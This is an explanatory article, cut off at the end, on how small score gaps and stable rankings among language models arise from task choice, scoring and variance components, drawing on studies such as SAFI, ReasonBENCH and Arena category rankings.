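# Comparing language models on many tasks: what small gaps and stable rankings show

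## What does it look like when tasks differ more than models?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI systems to compare them. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a task is usually a written question or instruction. Researchers score each answer, average the scores, and rank the models. The average scores of leading models are often within a few points of one another, even though all of the models do far better on some tasks than on others. A small gap may mean that the models are about equally good and that the choice between them hardly matters. But it can also result from the choice of tasks or the scoring method, in which case it shows little about the models.

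### Four models and 35 workplace skills

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) tested which workplace skills language models can perform in writing. They wrote 263 text tasks covering the 35 skills that O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses to describe jobs. A programming task might require working code, a reading task the contradictions between two passages, and a negotiation task a strategy for a dispute with several parties. Four models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, Mistral AI's Mistral Large, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each answered every task, producing 1,052 answers in total.

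A scoring program gave each answer between 0 and 10 points. From these points Jadhav and Danve computed a Skill Automation Feasibility Index (SAFI) for each skill:

$$\text{SAFI} = 10 \times \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4}{4}$$

Here *P<sub>1</sub>* to *P<sub>4</sub>* are the four models' average points, out of 10, on the tasks for that skill. The formula averages these four values and multiplies the result by ten to give a scale from 0 to 100.

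Results like these fit into a score table, with one row per model, one column per task or skill (a group of tasks of one kind), and a score in each cell. The SAFI table has four rows and 35 columns. Its row averages are 60.0 for Mistral Large, 58.2 for LLaMA, 56.7 for Qwen and 56.4 for Gemini. The model spread, which is the difference between the best and worst row averages, is 3.6 points. The column averages are highest for Mathematics (73.2) and Programming (71.8), and lowest for Reading Comprehension (45.5) and Active Listening (42.2). The task spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest column averages, is 31.0 points, more than eight times the model spread.

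Some of that disproportion arises because the distance between the highest and lowest value tends to grow with the number of values, and there are 35 skills but only four models. If both sets of averages came from bell curves of the same width, the spread across skills would still be about twice the spread across models. Mathematics and Programming are also outliers, and without them the spread across skills falls to 19.5. After allowing for both points, the skills still vary more than the models, but by roughly three to one.

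Jadhav and Danve conclude from the small gaps between models that performance on their tasks "may be more skill-dependent than model-dependent". They add that current leading models may have converged on similar strengths and weaknesses. They suggest that if broader tests confirm this, people planning for workforce changes need not follow each new model release.

A narrow spread of averages is not enough to support the claim about profiles, because a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in writing can have the same average as one with the opposite strengths. Jadhav and Danve do have some further evidence, since all four models score highest on the skills that O\*NET calls Technical and lowest on those it calls Content, which include reading, writing, speaking, listening and mathematics. But "converged" describes a change over time, and a study that tests each model at a single date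 can show only that the models are alike.

All these averages also depend on which tasks a test contains, how many there are of each kind, and how much each one counts. Eleven of the 35 skills are Technical and six are Content, but some Technical skills have only three tasks, while Content skills have ten. Weighting the seven published category scores by their number of skills gives an overall average of 58.7, but the mean of the four published model averages is 57.8. This is probably because the model averages count every task equally, which gives the low-scoring Content skills more weight. The 0.9-point difference is a quarter of the 3.6-point spread between the models.

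Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's domains from O\*NET, because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, law and biology.

### The same order at every level of difficulty

Jadhav and Danve labelled each task easy, medium or hard before testing. Their results by level make a small score table of their own:

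| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 54.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.9 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| *Model spread* | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The four models keep the same order in every column, but some of the gaps are too small for this to be strong support for the ranking. Qwen leads Gemini by a tenth of a point on the easy tasks, and LLaMA leads Qwen by a tenth on the medium ones, so scoring one or two answers differently could have reversed either pair. Only Mistral Large has a clear lead, and it shrinks to half a point on the hard tasks.

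The spread between the four models falls from 5.7 to 3.4 to 1.7 as the tasks go from easy to hard. All four models' scores rise from easy to hard, though harder tasks should lower them, so the spread isn't narrowing because the models all struggle with the hard tasks.

### What the averages hide

The models' ranking changes from skill to skill. In Mathematics, LLaMA scores 82 and Gemini 58, a gap of 24 points and the widest in the study. In Active Listening, scores range from 45 for LLaMA to 35 for Gemini. Mistral Large ranks first overall and at every level of difficulty, but it leads in neither skill. On many mid-range skills, where the average score is between 58 and 62, the four models score almost the same. The overall spread of 3.6 points combines many skills with hardly any gap and a few with a very large one, so it is little help to someone choosing a model for one of those few skills.

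Much of the Mathematics gap comes from Gemini. The four scores average 73.2, so Mistral Large and Qwen must average about 76 between them, and Gemini trails the mean of the other three by some 20 points. Jadhav and Danve note that Mistral Large beats Gemini by 57 to 48 on Content skills, the largest gap in any category, and they infer that a model's design and training data matter more for communication than for structured reasoning. But O\*NET classifies Mathematics as a Content skill. If LLaMA's 82 is the top score in Mathematics, Mistral Large must have scored at least 70 or so, and Mathematics alone accounts for between two and four of the nine points. The models differ most on the most structured skill in the category, which counts against the inference.

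### How the study scored answers

Many benchmarks use one language model to grade the answers of others. Jadhav and Danve avoided this because a model may favour its own output. Their program instead awards up to three points for completeness, three for depth, two for quality of reasoning, and a bonus of up to two for task difficulty. It estimates these qualities from the answer's length, structural markers, and words that usually accompany reasoning. It does not check whether the answer is correct, so a long, orderly, wrong answer can score higher than a short, correct one.

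This explains why scores rise, oddly, from easy tasks to hard ones. Harder tasks draw longer and more structured answers, which earn more points, and Jadhav and Danve call the result an artifact of their scoring, not a finding about ability. The difficulty bonus probably also raises scores on harder tasks, since it can add up to 20 points on the 100-point scale.

The scoring may have widened the task spread too. The program gives extra credit for calculations in Mathematics tasks and for functional code in Programming tasks, and these two skills score far above the rest. At the low end, a good answer to a reading or listening task may just be short. So the 31-point gap between Mathematics and Active Listening is not a clean measure of which tasks are easy or hard for language models.

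A score like LLaMA's 82 in Mathematics can be far from the model's accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.3 70B* page, the same model gets 42% on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a well-known set of competition problems, while the best model gets 98%. SAFI uses different problems, so the difference between 82 and 42 is not meaningful, but it would be wrong to read 82 as meaning that the model solves most mathematics problems.

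Jadhav and Danve report nearly all of this. They say that human experts would be better judges of the social skills, that skills with few tasks have less statistical power, and that SAFI covers only the part of a skill that fits into text. A model can discuss operating a machine, for example, without being able to operate one. They have also released the tasks, answers and code, so anyone can grade the 1,052 answers for correctness and check whether the 3.6-point difference remains.

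### Which models count as frontier-class

Jadhav and Danve describe their four models as frontier models, a term with no agreed threshold. The research group Epoch AI reads it strictly, drawing its frontier trend through models that were the state of the art on release. "Frontier-class" is looser and means close to the best available at a given date, so it means very little without the date. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked 2nd of 151 models when it came out in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now places it 44th of 242.

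On either reading, at least three of the four SAFI models were behind the frontier when the study appeared. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one general scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 159. LLaMA 3.3 70B scores 127, Qwen 2.5 72B scores 129, and the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash score between 141 and 143. Jadhav and Danve do not specify which Mistral Large they tested, but the versions Epoch AI lists score between 121 and 129.

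Gemini came last in SAFI, but on the general index it leads LLaMA and Qwen by at least 11 points, more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. This does not prove the SAFI ranking wrong, because a general index need not predict performance on every workplace skill. But Gemini's lead makes it hard to believe that the four models were as close in ability as they were in average SAFI score, and it fits the suspicion that the scoring program measured the form of an answer more than its quality.

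In December 2026 the two leading publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that they top the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when Epoch AI tried them on real office tasks, neither met its standard for its own employees. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks Fable first and Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the models whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December it was about three months behind the best closed models.

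These leaders show the same mixture of small and large gaps. Astra is about two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. On GDPx, a set of 206 very hard professional tasks from Kan and colleagues, Astra scores 19.3%, Fable 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%. Astra and Fable have switched places compared with the index, and Gemini's score is little more than half of Astra's. Safety filters block some of the tasks for Astra and Fable, so their true lead over Gemini may be larger. The order can also change within a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous pair of models from the same two companies. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

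A spread between models as small as SAFI's can have several causes. The models may be about equally able. The tasks may fail to separate them, perhaps because nearly every model can do them or nearly none can. The scoring may reward something all the models do, such as writing at length. Chance may have narrowed or widened the gap, since another 263 tasks would have given different averages. Models with similar designs and training text may also share strengths and weaknesses. Several of these can be true at once, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

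## How much of the variation in scores comes from the tasks and how much from the models?

The four averages in a comparison like Jadhav and Danve's summarise 140 scores, one for each model on each skill. The individual scores show whether a model's lead is steady from task to task or comes from a handful of tasks, which can't be seen from the averages. The usual way to find out is to split each score into parts and measure how much each part varies across the table.

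### The parts of a score

When model *m* attempts task *t* on run *r*, its score *X* is the sum of five parts:

$$X_{mtr} = \mu + M_m + T_t + I_{mt} + E_{mtr}$$

*μ* is the overall mean. *M* is the model effect, which is how far the model's average lies above or below the average of all models. *T* is the task effect, which is how far the task's average lies above or below the average of all tasks. *I* is the interaction, the part that neither average explains, because some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. *E* is run-to-run error, also called prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs.

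Suppose the overall mean is 60, a model is 2 points better than average, and a task is 15 points harder than average. We would expect the model to score 47 on that task. If it averages 52 over many runs, the interaction is +5. If one of those runs gives 50, the prediction noise on that run is −2.

The variance of each part is called its variance component. A large task component means some tasks are much harder than others for the models as a group, and a large model component means some models are better overall. If the interaction component is large, the models have different strengths. If the noise component is large, repeating the test would change many scores.

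This method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests and Robert Brennan later extended. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that researchers use the theory to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would generalize to others they consider equally acceptable. The researcher first has to choose the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In Kishore's example, the objects are 120 pieces of student writing and the language models are the examiners, so disagreement between models counts as error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) instead makes the AI system the object, which is the right choice for comparing models.

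### A table worked by hand

In this invented table, four models take tests of five skills, and there is no prediction noise:

| Model | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.6 | 76.8 | 62.7 | 46.8 | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| B | 90.2 | 75.6 | 60.9 | 45.6 | 30.2 | 60.5 |
| C | 89.8 | 74.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 59.5 |
| D | 89.4 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 43.2 | 29.4 | 58.5 |
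| *Average* | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 60 |

The model effects are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The gaps on Skills 1 to 5 are these effects multiplied by 0.4, 1.2, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.4 respectively, so the models differ most on Skill 3 and least on Skills 1 and 5.

The variation from each part is the sum of its squared values over all 20 cells. The task effects are +30, +15, 0, −15 and −30. Their squares add up to 2,250, which gives 9,000 across the four models. The squared model effects add up to 5, which gives 25 across the five skills. The interaction is what remains of each score after subtracting the overall mean, the model effect and the task effect. For Model A on Skill 3, it is 62.7 − 60 − 1.5 − 0 = 1.2. The squares of all 20 remainders add up to 7.2.

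The total variation in scores is 9,032.2. Tasks account for 99.6% of it, models for 0.3% and the interaction between the two for 0.1%. Yet on every skill, model A scores higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than D.

### Why the task effect cancels

The ranking can be so consistent because the task effect is the same for every model. When we subtract one model's score from another's on the same task, the overall mean and the task effect drop out:

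$$X_{At} - X_{Bt} = (M_A - M_B) + (I_{At} - I_{Bt}) + (E_{At} - E_{Bt})$$

So a large task share can't show that a gap between models is unreal. Two changes to the invented table make this plain.

If the skill averages were closer together, at 62, 61, 60, 59 and 58, the sum for the tasks would fall from 9,000 to 40. The models' share would rise from 0.3% to 35%, even though every gap between the models stayed the same.

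With the skill averages put back, we can add six points to model A's scores on Skills 1 and 4 and subtract six on Skills 2 and 5, then do the reverse for model D. All the row and column averages stay the same. But D now beats A on two of the five skills, and the sum for the interaction rises from 7.2 to 295.2, almost twelve times the sum for the models. A's lead over D is now much less trustworthy, even though the models' share is still 0.3%.

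What we need, then, is to compare the model effect with the interaction and the noise. In generalizability theory, the generalizability coefficient does this. With models as the object of measurement, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_I}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_E}{n_t n_r}}$$

where each *σ²* is a variance component, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of tasks and *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of runs per task. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that another set of tasks of the same kind would probably separate the models in much the same way. The task component does not appear in it. For the original invented table the coefficient is 0.93, and for the version with the six-point changes it is 0.

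The task component does matter for judging a model's absolute level, such as whether it reaches a pass mark. For this, Kishore gives a second formula, the dependability coefficient, which adds the task component to the error. This coefficient is only 0.01 for the original table. If the five skills are a random sample from a larger pool, another five would very probably put A ahead of D again, but A's average could easily be 50 or 70 instead of 61.5.

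*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaderboards of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It counts all unexplained variation in particular combinations of model and task as error, because this variation could change the models' order if someone repeated the evaluation.

However, some interaction doesn't change the order of the models. In the original invented table, it only makes the gaps between them larger on some skills than on others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a standard statistical model that allows only this kind of interaction. Overall ability can matter more on one question than on another, but the abler language model always has the better predicted chance of success. LSIRM, the alternative in the title, places language models and questions in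 a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the predicted chance, so one language model can be ahead of another on one question and behind it on the next.

### Separating interaction from prediction noise

Repeating the same tasks reduces prediction noise but not the interaction between model and task, because a model that is bad at a certain task will still be bad at it on the next run. To separate noise from interaction, researchers have to run each model more than once on each task, and many don't. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs and points out that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

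In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six benchmarks, which range from number puzzles and programming to writing sonnets. They divided the variation in scores on individual questions among the benchmarks, the models, the questions, the interactions between these, the repeats, and the length of the output. Together these factors account for 73.3% of the variation. The largest contributions come from question difficulty and from the interactions of models with benchmarks and with questions. The repeats account for only 0.6%.

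The 0.6% covers only the part of the prediction noise that shifts the score of an entire run. If a model gets one question right and another wrong, and then does the opposite on the next run, its total is unchanged and the repeat effect is zero. This variation is part of the unexplained 26.7%. Since the analysis already accounts for the model, the question and their interaction, most of that 26.7% probably comes from the same model answering the same question differently on different runs. Prediction noise would then make up about a quarter of the variation in single answers.

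Much of the variation between runs averages out over the 50 to 109 questions in each benchmark, but some remains. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, o4-mini outscored its nearest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each would put them in the wrong order about one time in eight.

### Two tests where the tasks dominate

*AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 80 tasks from university students' own work, including olympiad mathematics, debugging software and training neural networks. At least one AI agent had already failed each task or been very slow at it. Averaged over the models, scores range from 76.9 for language and creativity to 50.6 for reasoning in science and mathematics, a spread of 26.3 points. The model averages range from 71.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63.1 for MiniMax M2.7, a spread of 8.8. Lu and colleagues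 take this to mean that scores depend more on what a task tests than on which model attempts it.

Their table of average scores by category can be split up like the invented one. With equal weight for each of the six categories, the categories account for 69% of the variation, the models for 11%, and interaction and noise together for 20%. The models' share is almost 40 times what it was in the invented table, yet the generalizability coefficient is lower, about 0.63 against 0.93. The reason is that the models' order changes so much from category to category. GPT-5.4 comes first in language and creativity with 83.7 and last in applied tasks with 49.4. Opus leads only three of the six categories. (Lu and colleagues say four, but in research and analysis GPT-5.4 is ahead by a tenth of a point.)

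Averaging tasks into categories also hides a good deal of interaction between models and tasks. On a task to extract a family tree from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models scored between 86 and 92, while MiniMax and Qwen scored 3. On another task, converting a program from one machine-learning library to another, GPT-5.4 scored 0 and the other models scored between 74 and 90. Each model had a single attempt, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 lacks the ability or had one bad run. Across all 80 tasks, the average correlation between two models' scores is 0.54, which implies that task effects make up only a little over half of the variation in a model's scores from task to task, and interaction and noise make up the rest.

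*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller share for the models. It examines when a model no longer needs a "skill", a document of instructions that an agent can look up. The researchers generated a task for each skill and had four models attempt it three times without the document. The skill and its task together account for 62% of the variation in scores, the interaction between skill and model for 15%, and the models' overall strength for 0.4%. The remaining 23% or so is presumably prediction noise.

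The choice of model matters despite the 0.4% figure, because the four models need different documents. Wang and colleagues treat a document as unnecessary for a model that scores at least 0.8 out of 1 without it. By this rule, any two of the models differ on 14% to 23% of the skills, and all four have the same result on only 63%. Prediction noise explains only a little of this, since resampling one model's runs changes the result for 5% to 9% of skills. A separate threshold for each model would not solve the problem either, because the models differ in which skills they have and hardly at all in overall strength.

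The 62% is also hard to interpret, because with only one task per skill, we can't tell whether the skill was hard or just the task. Wang and colleagues generated a second task for 135 skills. In the main model's scores on a single run, the skill accounts for 34% of the variation, the particular task for 39% and the run for 27%. So a low score for a skill on one task may reflect the task more than the skill. Adding tasks therefore helps more than repeating them. With three attempts per skill, running three tasks once each led to wrong verdicts for 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% when one task was run three times.

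### Two tests where the models matter more

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 63 languages. On nine benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge, the model effect accounts for 66.7% of the variation in scores and the interaction between model and benchmark for 13.6%. On six reasoning benchmarks, the model effect accounts for only 12.7% and the interaction for 46.3%. A typical model effect is about 15 points on the first group and 6 on the second, while a typical interaction is about 6 points on the first and 12 on the second. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

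They attribute the large interaction on reasoning to benchmarks that test different abilities. The make-up of the two groups probably also explains part of the contrast. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, and a model that does well on one version usually does well on another. The reasoning group combines mathematics problems, which the models work out in writing, with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The two kinds differ in format and scoring as well as in the ability they require.

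*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model effect is the largest factor. In the study, 47 people put 62 questions to ten models and rated how far each answer departed from an expert-written reference answer. The models account for 52.4% of the variation, the questions for 16.5%, and interaction and noise for 31.1%. The model effect is the largest of the three in each of the six subject areas, ranging from 46% in coding to 81% in reasoning.

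But two of the ten systems produce nearly all of this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash have average deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, where lower is closer to the reference, and the other eight lie between 77.6% and 80.5%. For those eight alone, the published test statistics imply that differences between models account for about 2% of the variation in scores. Their scores also rise and fall together from question to question, with an average correlation of 0.90, so the questions must account for nearly 90% of the variation. Leaving out two systems, with the same questions, raters and scoring, therefore turns a strongly model-dependent result into a strongly task-dependent one.

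Even among those eight, a small model share doesn't mean that the models perform equally. Aledhari and colleagues call them statistically indistinguishable, but their test leaves the differences between questions in the error. Comparing the systems question by question removes those differences. Llama 4 Maverick averages 77.6% and ChatGPT 80.4%. That gap is too small to matter for many purposes, but it is remarkably steady, with Llama's answers closer to the reference on 50 of the first 57 questions.

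It is less clear what the gap measures. Random ratings would give an average deviation of 50%, so raters found most answers from the eight systems near 80% unlike the reference. An answer can differ from one particular reference and still be correct. A large share of variation from the models shows that the systems differ on the chosen measure, but that measure may have little to do with ability.

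### Why the shares differ so much

| Test | Models | Model effect | Task effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, six categories | 6 | 11% | 69% | 20%, with noise |
| Wang and colleagues, one task per skill | 4 | 0.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues, understanding | 7 | 66.7% | left out | 13.6% |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues, reasoning | 7 | 12.7% | left out | 46.3% |
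| Aledhari and colleagues, all systems | 10 | 52.4% | 16.5% | 31.1%, with noise |
| Aledhari and colleagues, eight similar systems | 8 | about 2% | about 88% | about 10%, with noise |

Most of the disagreement in this table comes from which models and tasks the researchers included. The seven models in Uppadhyay and colleagues' study range from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), and their average scores on understanding range from 35% to 74%. When models are this unequal, differences between them are bound to account for a large share of the variation. That share is small in a comparison of the few best models of one season, because those models are similar.

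The choice of tasks also affects the split, because tasks account for more of the variation when a test mixes very easy and very hard ones than when all are about equally difficult. Wang and colleagues replaced or dropped tasks that their main model could already do, which removed 859 of the 3,000 skills they attempted. This filtering lowers the main model's average more than the other models' averages, so it changes the variation due to models as well as the variation due to tasks.

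The percentages are also fractions of different totals. Uppadhyay and colleagues leave differences in difficulty between benchmarks out of their total, so their 66.7% can't be compared with the 11% from Lu and colleagues' table. Aledhari and colleagues found a model share of 52% when they averaged over the 47 raters, but 41% when they analysed the individual ratings, because the total then included disagreement between raters.

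With only a few models, estimates about models in general are very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies generalizability theory to models' scores on four safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the random variation. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and leaving out one benchmark raises it to 0.58. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance component for three models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136, so the true value could be over 50 times the estimate.

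### "More skill-dependent than model-dependent"

Jadhav and Danve suggest that performance depends more on the skill than on the model, and their table supports this, but only for the 35 skills and four models they compared. Including one much weaker model or choosing a narrower set of skills could have reversed the result.

The skill effect cancels out when two models take the same tasks, so it is no reason to dismiss the gaps between them. The choice of model can still matter. LLaMA and Gemini differ by 24 points in Mathematics, and that gap is both "skill-dependent" and "model-dependent" because it is a difference between models on one skill.

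The shares of variation also can't show whether people planning for workforce changes can ignore new models, because that depends on how scores change from one release to the next.

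## Would a different choice of tasks change the gap or the leader?

Changing the tasks or their weights nearly always changes the gap between two models. Changing the weights can change the leader only if each model is ahead on at least one skill.

### When new weights can change the leader

Suppose a test gives each skill *k* a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. If model A is ahead of model B by *g<sub>k</sub>* points on skill *k*, its overall lead is

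$$G = \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

The overall gap between models A and B is a weighted average of their gaps on the separate skills, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If A is ahead on every skill, the smallest gap is positive, and no choice of weights can put B ahead. In the invented table of four models and five skills, A leads D by 1.2, 3.6, 5.4, 3.6 and 1.2 points. Equal weights give a lead of 3.0. Other weights can move the lead anywhere from 1.2 to 5.4, but they cannot put D ahead of A.

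If different models lead on different skills, the overall leader depends on how the skills are weighted. Suppose A leads by 4 points on one skill and B leads by 6 on another. If *w* is the weight of the skill on which A leads, A's overall lead is 4*w* − 6(1 − *w*), or 10*w* − 6. B leads with equal weights, and A leads when *w* is above 60%. Weighting also changes the leader in the altered version of the invented table, where D beats A on Skills 2 and 5. A leads by 3.0 points on average, but D leads by 0.6 if those two skills are counted twice.

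Whether a model leads in every group of tasks can depend on how the tasks are grouped. Mistral Large beats LLaMA on SAFI's easy, medium and hard tasks, by 2.0, 2.7 and 0.5 points, so reweighting the three levels can't put LLaMA ahead. But LLaMA scores higher in Mathematics and in Active Listening, so a test that gave those two skills enough weight would reverse the order.

Leaving a skill out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If we drop the easiest and the hardest skill from the original invented table, the spread between the models rises from 3.0 to 4.2 points, and the models' share of the variation rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. The spread rises because the models differed least on the two skills we dropped.

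### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

A score table shows which model did better on the tasks it contains, but people usually want to know whether that result holds for other tasks. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes a benchmark's purpose as measuring performance that carries over from its own questions to a range of real tasks. For that, we have to treat the tasks as a sample and ask how much the gap between models would change with a different sample.

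When two models take a new set of tasks, the task effects still cancel, but each new task brings its own interactions. If each model's interaction has variance *σ²<sub>I</sub>* and the two are unrelated, their difference has twice that variance, and averaging over *n<sub>t</sub>* tasks divides it by *n<sub>t</sub>*. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical deviation from one sample of tasks to the next, is therefore about

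$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2_I}{n_t}}$$

On the reasoning benchmarks in Uppadhyay and colleagues' study, a typical interaction was about 12 points. At that size, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 7.6 points for 5 tasks and 2.4 for 50, and prediction noise adds to it. A 3-point gap on 5 tasks would be almost no evidence of which model is better on tasks of that kind.

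Anyone who has both models' scores on each task can compute the standard error of the average gap without estimating the interaction. It is the standard deviation of the per-task gaps divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For A and D, the average gap is 3.0 points in both versions of the invented table, but the standard error is 0.8 points in the original and 5.4 in the altered table.

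In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named the mistake of ignoring the error that comes from the choice of test items, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Psychologists at the time checked whether a result would hold for other participants, but often not whether it would hold for other words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants if the words stayed the same, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*,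 tests that allowed for variation among only participants or only words could produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20 items, using 500 random lists for each condition. It was right 48.2% of the time with lists of "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual margin of error for the higher figure is about 4.4 points, far less than the 18.6-point difference. That margin covers only what the researchers varied within each condition, here the particular list, so it is a lower bound on the true uncertainty. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these figures don't show how well current models count.

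Psychologists now mostly use mixed-effects models, regressions that estimate how much results vary between items as well as between conditions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model benchmarks. It also notes that significance testing in evaluations of generated text became rarer between 2022 and 2024.

### How designers choose tasks

The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but benchmark tasks seldom are. The research-methods blog Data Colada makes a similar complaint about psychology papers on choosing test materials, which have implicitly treated any set of materials as random or representative. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks for a reason, and that reason can favour one model.

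Many designers keep the tasks that current models fail, as Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. Suppose models A and B each solve 100 of 200 candidate tasks, and 70 of those are the same. If the designers test only A and keep the 100 tasks it fails, B can solve 30 of them and A none, so two equally good models end up 30 points apart. In practice, prediction noise narrows this gap because A will solve a few of those tasks on a second attempt. Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model that had no part in the filtering will still tend to look better than it should.

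Others keep tasks because they separate models well. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes FineTasks, a project in which Hugging Face tested 185 candidate tasks in nine languages and kept 96. The criteria included low noise and a consistent ordering of the models. These criteria are sensible, but selecting tasks this way partly accounts for a steady ranking on the 96. Such a ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the same ranking on all 185 would have been.

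A task that appears twice in nearly the same form counts twice, so it pulls the average towards whichever model is better at it. Near-duplicates also make a test look larger than it is. In the example above, the standard error for fifty tasks would be about 5.4 points instead of 2.4 if they were really ten tasks in five versions each.

### Rankings that change with the category

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where users see two models' answers to a prompt side by side and vote for the better one. The users write the prompts, so they decide what the test contains. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They grouped the prompts into 53 categories and found that about 30% of prompts concerned programming and AI. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. More than 1,000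 prompts were bare greetings, and users still chose a winner for 79% of them.

Jung and colleagues then ranked the models by win rate within each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and server questions, but fell to 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics.

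Chance explains some of this reshuffling. Each model has only about 70 decided votes per category on average, so luck alone can move its win rate by about six points, and many of the 53 models have similar win rates. Win rates also depend on which opponents a model happened to be paired with. But minimax-m1 won 138 of its 168 decided votes in mathematics, far too many to be luck, and it is also hard to attribute to luck that three models from one company rose together in data processing. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who needed a model for data processing.

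Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users pick the categories they care about, set the weights and see how the ranking changes. This makes the choice of weights visible, but it also lets people try different weights until their favourite model comes first. It is therefore best to choose the weights before looking at the scores.

### Subject labels can miss where models differ

Choosing categories helps only if the models' strengths vary by category, and Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which they mostly don't. In their benchmark, *Science Prediction Universe*, an AI agent is given the setup of real laboratory experiments and predicts how the candidates rank on the measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The 100 public tasks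 come from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Tu and colleagues tested twelve models, one of them at two levels of effort, for a total of 13 configurations.

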